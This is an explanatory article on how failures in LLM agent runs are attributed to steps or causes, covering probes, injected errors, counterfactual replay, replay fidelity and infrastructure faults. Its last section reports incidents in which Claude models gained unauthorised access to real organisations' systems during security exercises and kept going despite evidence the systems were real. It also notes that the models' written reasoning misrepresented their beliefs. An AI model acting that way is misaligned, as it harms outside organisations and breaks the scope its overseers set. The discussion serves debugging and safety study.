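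Methods that learn without labelled steps are a useful comparison for trained probes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* describes one that learns what a model's internal activity looks like during successful runs, then flags steps that depart from it. When Jin and colleagues tested it, it picked out the labelled step in 9.7% of the shorter runs and 5.2% of the longer ones, compared with 16.4% and 5.8% for random guessing. The internal activity may still contain information about the mistake, since an unusual step need not be a mistake. But the result suggests that the labels contribute much of a trained probe's success. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that learns from failed runs without step labels and does better than the one trained only on successful runs. It can't learn the annotators' preferences directly from step labels,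 so its success is easier to interpret.

Grafting is meant to make the model name the correct step in its own answer. The researchers look for attention heads that focus on the labelled step in the training runs, and for other heads that strongly influence which step number the model writes. On a new transcript, they pick a step by a vote among the first group of heads, then add a signal for that step's number to the second group. Accuracy was higher than with the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs.

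This makes grafting a useful way to improve a small judge, but it is weak evidence that the judge already encoded the answer. The researchers used the labels to choose the voting heads, so a head that usually focuses on early steps could qualify. They also inserted the chosen number into the computation that produces the answer, so the judge would tend to write that number whether or not it already encoded the answer. With grafting, the two Gemma models scored 23.8% and 22.2% on the shorter runs, below the 26.0% for always naming the second step.

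Jin and colleagues offer better evidence that internal activity carries information about failures. They trained an encoder on a language model's activity during 1,496 failed runs from outside Who&When, then tested it on Who&When. It identified the right step in 45.4% of the shorter runs and 33.3% of the longer ones. What it learned must therefore apply beyond its training runs, though it could include labelling habits that the two collections share.

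### Errors that researchers inject

Human labels are slow to produce, and experts often disagree about them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead creates failures whose labels are known in advance. The researchers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, and introduce an error there, so the label is that step. In the shop, they could take a run in which the agent correctly paid $40, replay it up to the search, and make the agent open last year's policy. The researchers produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, in three modalities (kinds of data).

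Methods score much higher on these failures. The table shows Jin and colleagues' results for 1,251 text-only runs from *Who&When Pro* and for the two parts of the original benchmark.

| Method | Injected errors | Original, shorter runs | Original, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.7% | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 33.3% | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 63.6% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
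| Jin and colleagues' encoder | 91.4% | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The task is even easier on single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes them from its test because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

Some of the difference comes from the length of the runs, since a random guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer steps. We can correct for this by dividing each method's gain over random guessing by the largest possible gain. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, achieves about 51% of the possible gain on injected errors, 19% on the shorter original runs and 14% on the longer ones. The encoder's scores are harder to compare, because Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from *Who&When Pro* for the first column but on a separate collection for the other two.

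Step-by-step reading probably suits injected errors because everything before the error comes from a run that succeeded, so a judge can usually stop at the first serious mistake. In an ordinary failure, the judge first has to pass over mistakes that did no lasting harm. Naagarajan and Streif also examined TRAIL, a collection of 143 real agent transcripts. Of these, 81% contained more than one annotated error, and the average across the collection was four.

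Injecting an error is also an intervention. The same beginning led to success without the error and to failure with it, which is better causal evidence than an annotator's opinion. But language models vary between runs, so one success and one failure don't prove that the error made the difference. Suppose that, from the chosen point, the refund agent overpays 30% of the time without the injected error and 60% of the time with it. About half of the failed runs would then carry the wrong label. Researchers can detect this by rerunning the agent several times from the same point without the error.

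Even with correct labels, injected errors may not resemble those that agents make on their own. Injection can only start from tasks that the agent sometimes completes, whereas many real failures happen on tasks that are too hard for it. The inserted mistake may also be written in a slightly different style, which a trained encoder could detect instead of the error itself. The method that flags departures from successful runs scored only 16.5% on *Who&When Pro*, worse than guessing, which is some evidence that the inserted mistakes don't stand out in a simple way. An encoder trained on thousands of examples could still find a subtler difference.

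It could also learn where the injected errors tend to fall. Jin and colleagues found that naming the first step was right only 7.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for guessing, so the labels aren't spread evenly. They didn't report scores for naming the middle or last step, and Naagarajan and Streif didn't include *Who&When Pro* in their study. Until someone reports those scores, we can't tell how much of the 91.4% comes from position.

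Training on artificial failures helps somewhat with natural ones. AgenTracer, which was trained on artificial failures, clearly beat the positional rule on the shorter Who&When runs but not on the longer ones. Researchers can therefore use injected errors to train judges and to reject those that fail on easy cases, but they still need natural failures, including runs with several causes, to estimate how well a judge will work in practice. *CoEvo-RSI* keeps only single-error runs in its training data, which makes the labels clear but leaves the judge untrained on failures with several causes.

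### Imagining a correction

A judge can also consider what would have happened if a step had been different. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) has a language model list the possible mistakes in a transcript and draw a graph of how the steps depend on one another. The model links an earlier step to a later one only if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then chooses a suspect step, generates hypothetical corrections to it and to the steps linked with it, and predicts how each would change the outcome. This improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

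If the model applies these conditions strictly, the graph will omit some real causes. When the old policy and the promise in memory are each enough to cause the $80 refund, neither is necessary, so neither gets a link to the payment. When the overpayment requires both a bad search and a missed date check, neither is enough by itself, so again neither gets a link.

Relaxing the conditions would fix the graph, but the model would still lack information. If the agent never opened the note in memory, the transcript doesn't contain it. A judge that imagines the current policy in place of the old one will reasonably predict a payment of $40, even if the real agent would have found the note and paid $80.

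Judges can still narrow the search. On the CaptainAgent runs in TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' encoder ranked the labelled step first only 35.7% of the time, but in the top five 78% of the time. These runs are fairly short, so five random steps would include the labelled one up to about 63% of the time. The shortlist is therefore modestly better than chance, and an engineer who can rerun the system could test all five steps.

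## Can replaying a run show what caused its failure?

An engineer with a few suspect steps can test them by counterfactual replay, which means restoring the run to an earlier state, changing one thing and letting it continue. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for teams of agents, treats every attribution as a hypothesis to test by intervention. To test whether the old policy caused the $80 refund, the engineer would:

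1. Restore the conversation, the memory, the order database and everything else that could affect the outcome to their state just before the old policy arrived.
2. Replace the old policy with the current one and change nothing else.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end 20 times, restoring the state each time.
4. Do the same with the old policy left in place.
5. Compare how often the customer receives $80.

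Suppose the agent overpays in 12 of 20 continuations with the old policy and in 1 of 20 with the current one. If these rates are accurate, then of all the overpayments that happen with the old policy, at most

0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 8%

would have happened with the current one too. With only 20 continuations on each side, the true limit could be several times higher.

### Why not start the task again?

Running the whole task again is easier, because the engineer doesn't have to restore anything. But a new run can differ from the old one long before it reaches the suspect step.

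In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting each task up to three times, with no advice about what had gone wrong, produced a success in 6.9% of cases. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. All the systems ran at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choices. A changed outcome after a restart is therefore weak evidence that the engineer fixed anything.

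Their own system, SymTrace, records every reply that the agents receive from models and tools. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and answers their requests from the recording until a chosen step, then switches to live models and tools. If a request before that step differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. Such replays reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for full restarts. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the recording covered two or three events, and 26 points when it covered nine or more.

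### Five things to change

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, offers five interventions at a step.

| Intervention | In the refund run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Let the agent write its search query again | Whether the outcome depended on a choice the agent could have made differently |
| Force an action | Make it search for "current returns policy" | Whether a particular action would have helped |
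| Replace a tool's result | Return the current policy | Whether the result influenced what followed |
| Edit the earlier context | Delete "when in doubt, favour the customer" | Whether the instruction influenced what followed |
| Swap the model | Let another model take over | Whether a different model would recover from this point |

Shah bases attribution on the first of these. *AgenTracer* uses the second, replacing the agent's actions with better ones chosen by an oracle. The two can give different results. If the agent always leaves "current" out of its query, redrawing the query changes nothing, although a better query would have prevented the failure. Redrawing therefore works well for finding occasional mistakes but poorly for finding consistent ones.

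Resampling a step also requires resampling every later one, because each later choice depends on earlier steps, which may have changed. A harmless early step can therefore appear to matter, so Shah chooses the last step with a detectable effect.

An engineer can instead score each step by subtracting the next step's success rate from its own. Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides on the wrong amount half the time and sends the request. Redrawing the lookup or the decision gives a 50% chance of success, and redrawing the request gives 0%. The lookup gets 50 − 50 = 0 points and the decision gets 50 − 0 = 50. But with 20 continuations per step, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. Using the same random draws for both sets of continuations would reduce this error, but Shah notes that this is hard once the conversations diverge.

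Shah tested the method on small artificial models with planted causes, and it found the planted step. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show how well the method finds causes in a language model's runs.

### Repairs that succeed by luck

*CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible for a failure if any one of several proposed repairs to it succeeds, so it can blame a step when the agent merely recovered by chance. If an agent recovers by itself in 20% of continuations, the chance that at least one of five useless repairs appears to work is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With three repairs, the usual number in *CausalFlow*, it is 49%. The paper's results suggest that this is a real problem. In one check on 100 failed runs on school mathematics problems, with five proposed repairs per step, at least two repairs succeeded at 615 of 825 steps. That is more than six steps per repaired run, which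 is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps.

There are other reasons to doubt *CausalFlow*'s attributions. The prompt for the model that proposes repairs includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, proposals succeeded less often on the two sets of web tasks, by 21 and 6 points, but not on mathematics or programming. Only the programming tasks had a program that could run the repaired steps and test the result. On the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. The paper also reports the "precision" of its attributions, but it counts a credited step as correct if some repair there succeeds, which is the same test it used to credit the step. The repairs can still be useful. *CausalFlow* turned 42.7% of failures into successes by its own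 measure, but we can't tell how many of those runs would have succeeded on a second attempt without a repair.

The remedy is a placebo, as in a drug trial. In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis use the agent's own action, repeated from the same step, as the placebo. They run five continuations with the placebo and five with the intervention, then subtract the placebo result from the intervention result.

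They also restarted the failed runs at random steps with the original action and no repair. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time. When they restarted the same runs at the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the agents succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. The chance of a lucky recovery depends heavily on where the run restarts, so the placebo has to restart at the same step as the repair.

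A placebo removes this bias but not the noise. If the true success rate is 20% with or without a repair, the repair will still beat its placebo in about 34% of comparisons with five continuations for each, and by at least two successes in about 11%. Five continuations per failure are enough for an average over many failures, but an engineer investigating one failure needs more.

### What the best models can repair

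ReplayRCA's failures come from a simulated online shop, where small language models process refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Software checks that the final records are exactly right, with refunds correct to the cent. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task and rarely recovered when restarted. That left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

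Thirteen models then received each transcript and the fact that the run had failed, but not the reason. Each returned one step and one replacement action. The benchmark discards or shortens free text in that action, so a model can't use it to pass the agent a set of instructions.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a gain of 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with a gain of 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model is best. Settings also affect the scores. Haiku's rose to 47.4 when it could reason for longer.

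These gains are much better evidence of understanding than agreement with a label, because a wrong diagnosis rarely produces a working repair. The two measures may also rank models differently. When Canale and Soulis treated the step that the other models chose most often as the correct label, GPT-6 Astra ranked first by agreement with this label but eighth by repairs. The rank correlation between the measures was 0.43. Part of the mismatch is probably noise, since rankings from two random halves of the failures correlated at only 0.47.

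A single diagnosis is less dependable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them.

The method also depends on failures that recur. Canale and Soulis tried to collect harder failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts, they found only three repeatable failures, and when restarted without help, the agent recovered from these 60% to 80% of the time. As agents improve, more of their failures may be ones they often recover from without help. Replay can then show that the agent usually succeeds from a given point, but there is little left to repair.

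### A working repair may leave the cause untouched

Canale and Soulis say their score measures effective repair, not the original cause. In their example, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would work, so both repairs get full credit.

The second repair, like a fixed $40 limit on refunds, would work whatever the cause, so the engineer learns almost nothing from it about why the agent went wrong. To find out, the engineer has to change the suspected cause and let the agent choose the amount. If the agent then requests $40, the suspected cause mattered. If it still requests $80, a second cause, sufficient on its own, may be hiding the first one's effect.

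A rerun sometimes succeeds even though the original fault remains. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages the system had collected didn't contain the observations. The system didn't find them in a full rerun either, but it answered 30%, with a note that it was relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

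Luan and colleagues also built a repair method that looks for symptoms such as repeated actions, rewinds to the point where they appear, and gives the agent advice. It repaired 20.15% of the failures with one attempt each, compared with 3.73% for intervening at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. This is good evidence that the method helps, but the random-step version had no information about symptoms. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice. Giving the same advice at random steps would help separate the two.

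An investigator can also change the agent's record of events without changing the events themselves. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits only what the model sees at one decision, to test whether missing or buried information misled the agent. But some edits create situations that could never occur. If the shop has already paid $80 and the investigator rewrites the history to show $40, the record no longer matches the shop's account. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that such a test measures the effect of what the agent sees while the state of the world stays the same. Measuring the full effect of the error requires replaying the run from before the error happened.

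### Is the restored run the same run?

All of this assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot and restored it five times. They confirmed that the copies were identical by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data.

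The five copies always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the random number generator. A program's "random" numbers come from a fixed sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. The snapshot included everything except the run's position in this sequence, so each restored copy started from the beginning instead of where the original run had left off. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 points matched at both failure rates.

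The difference appeared only when comparing a restored copy with the original run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning. An engineer who compared only restored copies with each other would have found nothing wrong with the snapshot.

The average over many independent continuations could still be right, because the copies faced tool failures at the same rate as the original, though at different moments. But continuations that share a seed aren't independent. If five of them make the same calls, they encounter the same tool failures, and the engineer has effectively tested one set of circumstances five times. In this experiment the final grade never changed, because the script retried each tool until it worked. A language model might give up or try something else, but the researchers didn't measure that.

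Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of X in its history:

- Continue the agent from a restored state with X removed, replaced or attributed to a different source. Repeat this unless the replay is exact. A cheaper method is acceptable if researchers have validated it against such tests.
- Restore the run without editing the history, measure how often it matches the original, and publish the rate, which they call a replay certificate.
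- State whether the conclusion requires an exact match or only the same distribution of outcomes, and set the required rate or margin in advance.
- Show that the comparison would have detected a mismatch.

They found that no earlier method, including Causal Agent Replay, reported such a measured certificate, and their own experiments don't apply the full standard either. Canale and Soulis come close, because their software repeats every recorded action and checks that every result is identical before it intervenes, and their environment has no randomness to reproduce. Meeting the full standard is a lot of work for a company that wants to debug one refund, but the second item is worth the effort even then, because an engineer who skips it may be studying a different run.

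### What has to match?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show that the rate of successful replay depends on what the researcher compares. They took all 71 failures from an old set of GPT-4o runs on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as messaging and payments. They reran the recorded code without calling a model, twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 replays. One setting used the declared seed, and the other also reset the random number generator before every interaction.

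| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished within the time limits, so its final state is unknown. The gap shrinks from 26 runs in the first row to four in the second because most mismatches were in the printed expiry times of login tokens.

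The printed output may still matter, because an agent reads it and could act differently if the text were different. Replaying fixed code can't show whether the agent would.

Matching results also don't guarantee that the run will continue in the same way. Liu and Lu made the same password-reset request in two reconstructions of one run, both of which had passed every check. Both returned the same reply but stored different data, including different reset codes. The difference disappeared when the two shared a random state, and it was harmless because both codes could be valid. A second test on the same run found a difference with a practical effect. One reconstruction had received 20 different login tokens, while the other had received the same token repeatedly. After a logout, a request with the first token could still change a playlist in one reconstruction but not in the other. They wrote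 these extra requests themselves, so we don't know how often an agent would run into such a difference.

### Models that won't repeat themselves

Most companies rent their models from a provider, and the same request can produce different replies. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeating a result when the seed and settings are the same. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results vary even at temperature 0, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes the variation to unannounced model updates, changes to the provider's low-level software and the processing of requests in batches.

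Repeating the same request can produce very different outputs. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending a provider the same request 50 times with a fixed seed, asking for a program that models a small simulated environment. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 were completely correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model and reproduced none of them, but they reproduced all 34 calls to a model they served themselves. Four calls are too few to estimate how often hosted calls can be reproduced, but running an open-weight model on one's own hardware is the most promising way to replay a run exactly.

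Counterfactual replay can tolerate much of this variation because recorded replies keep everything before the chosen step fixed, and repeated continuations measure the variation after it. A change in the model during the experiment is more harmful. If the provider updates the model between the placebo runs and the repair runs, the update may look like the effect of a repair. *Belief-State Engine* reduces this risk by running paired comparisons on the same day and using a fixed model version where the provider offers one. Once a provider withdraws the model, the engineer can only continue the run with a different one, and the results describe what the replacement would have done.

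### Actions that can't be undone

Replaying the refund run 40 times on the live system could send the customer 40 payments. The engineer therefore needs a copy of the shop's systems or a simulated version of each tool. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and exclude real ones with side effects, and Canale and Soulis work entirely inside a simulation. The evidence that replay works comes mostly from environments that are easy to reset.

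Recorded results can replace a tool only while the agent keeps making the same requests. After an intervention, the agent may search for something new that has no recorded result. Calling the live service instead can introduce a different fault. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run because the system had sent too many requests.

For the refund, the engineer could stop each continuation when the agent requests a payment and record the amount. This is safe and tests everything up to the request. But if the agent correctly asked for $40 and the real tool paid the full order price, every continuation will look like a success. A simulated tool that pays what the agent requests will hide the fault too.

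## What if the cause lies outside the language model?

Suppose the refund agent correctly asked for $40 and the refund tool paid $80. An investigator who can change only the agent's actions will still find a change that prevents the overpayment. If the agent had passed the case to a human colleague, for example, the tool would never have run. The investigator will therefore name the refund request as the cause, although the request was correct. Investigators using this method can't identify the tool as the cause because they never vary what the tool does.

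### Choosing what to vary

Halpern and Pearl model a situation with variables and equations. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has chosen them, which equations are right is a fully objective matter that interventions can check. After a serious traffic accident, for example, an engineer may blame the road design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and all four can be true of the same accident.

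Leaving out a variable can also change which of the remaining variables count as causes. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and breaks it. If the causal model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, their definition counts both throws as causes. If it also records which rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. A log has a similar gap if it contains the agent's request and the customer's final balance but not what the tool did in between.

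*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) calls the choice of variables a powerful tool that people can abuse. The company that supplies the refund tool has a reason to prefer an analysis that varies only the agent, while the company that supplies the model has a reason to prefer one that varies only the tool. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to a court case, where a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to justify the model behind that claim. An investigator of an LLM-based system can at least list the components the analysis held fixed, so readers know which causes it could not have found.

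### A payment whose settlement message is lost

*CausalLoss-Fin* measures what happens when an analysis omits the infrastructure. It uses a simulated business in which an agent decides whether to ship goods before a deadline. Four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed, receive messages about each payment. The simulator can delay, duplicate, drop or reorder those messages.

In one episode, a customer's $24.99 payment goes through, but the network drops the confirmation message to the processor. The agent keeps checking the processor, sees no sign of the payment and refers the case to someone else. The business ends up $28.00 worse off than if the settlement time had been known in advance.

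An analysis that varies only the agent's actions attributes the full $28.00 loss to the agent's decision not to ship the goods at the start. In hindsight, the agent should have shipped them, since that would have avoided the loss. But it had no evidence at that point that the money had arrived, so the analysis explains the loss poorly.

The simulator can also repair individual messages and rerun the episode. The episode contained seven faults, but only two were needed for the loss, the dropped message and a change in the order of messages at the bank feed. Repairing either one would have prevented the loss, so each has a Shapley value of $14.00.

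### An exact split of the loss

To divide a loss between the agent and the infrastructure, *CausalLoss-Fin* compares three situations. Let L(π, w) be the loss of agent π in the world w as it was, with all its faults. Let w₀ be the same world with every message repaired, and let π* be the best available program that uses no hidden information. Then

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀).

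The first bracket is the infrastructure effect, the second is the policy difference, and the last term is a remainder that even the best program would have lost. (A policy here is whatever chooses the actions, not the shop's rules on refunds.)

Suppose an agent loses $50 on an order. If every message had been repaired, the agent would have lost $20 and the best program would have lost $5. The infrastructure effect is $30, the policy difference is $15 and the remainder is $5.

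If the agent would instead have lost $60 with every message repaired, the infrastructure effect is −$10, because the faults helped the agent. The policy difference is then $55 and the remainder is still $5. Faults helped on average for one program that ships as soon as the ledger shows any activity. It sometimes avoided a bad order because the message it would have acted on was missing. The policy difference can also be negative, since the program that is best overall may do worse than another on a particular order. The three numbers always add up to the loss, but they aren't percentages of blame.

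The split is exact but not unique. It repairs the messages first and then replaces the agent. Someone could equally replace the agent first and then repair the messages. For a program that imitates a typical agent loop, with an average loss of $134, the paper's averages imply these two results:

| | Repair the messages first | Replace the agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure effect | $80 | $0 |
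| Policy difference | $23 | $103 |
| Remainder | $31 | $31 |

*CausalLoss-Fin* reports only the first version, in which infrastructure accounts for most of the loss. But the best program lost $31 on average with or without the faults, so in the second version infrastructure accounts for none of it. Both versions are correct, because repairing the messages would have saved this agent $80, and a better agent would have saved $103 without any repairs. The $80 figure is useful to the engineer who maintains the network and the $103 figure to the one who maintains the agent, but a manager can't tell from either version alone whose fault the loss was.

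The infrastructure can also be divided into causes in more than one way. *CausalLoss-Fin* first treated each type of fault, such as delay or duplication, as a separate cause. In 199 of 240 episodes, the separate effects did not add up to what had happened. Reordering appeared to have no effect when it was the only type of fault switched on, because messages could change places only after delays had bunched them together. With the other faults present, it accounted for a fifth of the messages that arrived at a different time. The paper therefore treats each affected message as a separate cause.

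### Faults planted in 545 episodes

*CausalLoss-Fin* tested several attribution methods by adding known faults to cases that its programs had handled correctly. It also added harmless faults as distractors. Without them, a rule that always picked the earliest message as the cause had scored 100%. In a fourth group of cases, which contained no harmful faults, the program lost money through its own decisions. The table shows how often each method identified the true cause.

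| What caused the loss | Episodes | Vary only the agent's actions | Repair one message at a time | Find the smallest set of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 169 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, both needed | 126 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, either enough | 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The agent's decision | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent-only analysis attributed all 365 infrastructure episodes, and $114,383.40 of losses, to the agent. Its scores are identical to those of a rule that always identifies the last irreversible action as the cause.

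Much of this table follows from the definitions. An analysis with no variable for messages can't identify a message as the cause, so it had to score zero in the first three groups, as the paper says. Repairing one message at a time had to fail when either fault alone was enough to cause the loss. The perfect scores in the last column confirm that the software works, but they are also unsurprising, because the simulator replays each episode exactly and the method can keep trying repairs until the loss disappears.

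The paper also presents as a measurement that repairing what the agent-only analysis identified recovered 0% of the loss. The test counted only repairs to messages, and the analysis identifies only actions, so the result could only be 0%. In the $28.00 episode, making the agent ship at the start would have recovered the whole loss. The 0% therefore means that the analysis is no use to someone who can repair only the network, though it might still be useful to a developer who can change the agent.

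The paper measured how often faults interact in a separate set of 320 episodes. In 27.8% of them (95% confidence interval 23.3% to 32.3%), the savings from repairing each message by itself didn't add up to the saving from repairing them all. In the $28.00 episode, for example, each of two repairs saves the full $28.00. In 5.6% of the episodes, no single repair saved anything, although repairing every message did. Finding the smallest set of repairs took 2.3 replays per episode on average, while computing full Shapley values took 280.1. However, when two faults were both needed to cause the loss, the smallest set may name only one of them, because repairing either is enough to prevent it.

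These rates describe one simulator and could be very different in a real payment system. The "agents" were deterministic programs, not language models, and always responded to the same messages in the same way. With a language model, an engineer would have to repeat every repair many times to separate its effect from chance. The simulated faults could cause harm only by changing what the agent saw. A refund tool that pays the wrong amount moves money directly, so the analysis would need another variable to include it.

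Existing replay methods could include such variables. *CausalLoss-Fin* criticises Causal Agent Replay for not letting investigators vary infrastructure faults. This is true of Shah's method for assigning blame, which redraws the agent's decisions, but the same software can also replace a tool's result. Knowing what to replace is harder. The processor's reply that the payment was still pending accurately reflected what it had received. The reply contains no sign of a lost message, so the investigator would need the bank's own records to suspect one.

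### Faults in what the agent retrieves

A method can include the right variable and still miss the cause. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults in the documents that an agent retrieved, let the agent continue, and tested whether several methods could identify which search had gone wrong.

For one question, the agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a joint commission with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. Its three searches established, in order, that he was born in Indonesia, that the other country was East Timor, and that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers then changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second search's results. When the agent continued from there, it answered that the president's name wasn't provided. Of five methods, two attributed the error to the first search, one to the third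 search and one to the final answer. Only one correctly identified the second search.

For their main comparison, the researchers used three-search questions and an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They emptied the search results, replaced them with irrelevant documents, or added false or outdated claims. The table shows how many of the 100 resulting failures each method traced to the right search.

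| Search with the planted fault | Failures | Word overlap | Language-model judge | Repair one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 39 | 11 | 22 |
| Second | 36 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 21 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 39 | 29 | 41 |

Always naming the first search would have been right 43 times, so no method beat that overall. The word-overlap method names the earliest search whose results contain too little of the correct final answer. Results from early searches rarely contain the final answer even when nothing is wrong, so the method named the first search in 96 of the 100 failures. It could look excellent in a test with faults planted only at the start.

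The researchers also changed single facts in otherwise relevant documents, as in the East Timor example. In the 51 failures where the fault was in the second search, the judge was right in 25 and the repair method in 30, which isn't a significant difference. The repair method reruns one search, keeps the results of all the others and makes the agent answer. A variant that also lets the agent repeat the later searches was right in only 7.

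The variant probably did badly because it let the agent rerun later searches. Pothuru and colleagues altered the agent's copy of the results but left the underlying documents intact, so a repeated search returns clean results. Suppose the altered results came from the second search. If the variant repairs the first search and lets the agent continue, the agent runs the second search again, the failure disappears, and the method wrongly identifies the first search as the cause. Keeping the later results fixed avoids this mistake but can cause another. If the agent has already used a false fact to choose its later searches, correcting only the original result may not change the answer. An investigator therefore has to decide what to hold fixed as well as what to vary.

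A wrong answer often contained no sign of the fault. In the 527 cases with a changed fact, the agent still answered correctly in 350, repeated at least part of the false fact in 60 and went wrong in some other way in 117. An engineer who looked for the false fact in the wrong answers would miss about two thirds of the failures.

As with other injected errors, some of those failures may have had nothing to do with the planted fault. The researchers haven't yet measured how often the agent fails when they restart it without one. In the main comparison, the agent failed in only 100 of 584 attempts with a planted fault, or 17%. If it would have failed 5% of the time anyway, nearly 30% of the labels could be wrong. All three methods in the table also received the correct answer to the question, which an engineer seldom has after a real failure.

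### When the setup and the model both contribute

Real incidents rarely have a planted cause, and the people who investigate them may change their minds. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models act as their developers intend).

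In September, Anthropic revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now described the models' behaviour as a second failure. The July account had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described the targets as simulated. Anthropic later concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on that reasoning.

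The new evidence came from interventions. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be probably from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the models from points in their original runs and changed what they saw.

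| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the internet was real (Mythos 5) | The model more often acknowledged that it might be real, but its actions hardly changed |
| An explicit statement that the system was real (Mythos 5) | It always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope (Mythos 5) | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
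| Signs that access was not authorised (Claude Opus 4.7) | Actions involving the real system fell from about 69% to 23% |
| A permitted way to end an impossible task (an internal research model) | It always ended the task within four turns of losing its original target |

These results support both explanations. Clearer instructions and a way to stop would probably have prevented some of the harm, so other parts of the setup contributed besides the open internet access. But Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that copies of it could interpret correctly, so the setup wasn't the only problem.

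Replacing the model also made a difference. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it held back in about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. But at a similar point in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each of these tests covered a single turn and made the new model continue from another model's actions, so they don't show how a whole run with Opus 5 would have gone. The longer tests relied on another model to simulate the tools' replies.

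In Anthropic's view, the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and in that sense the setup caused them. But that explanation omits the models' disregard of the evidence, which could cause harm in a correctly configured system too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions. That test can't show what the model would have done in these ones, but it does show that such behaviour can occur without this configuration error.

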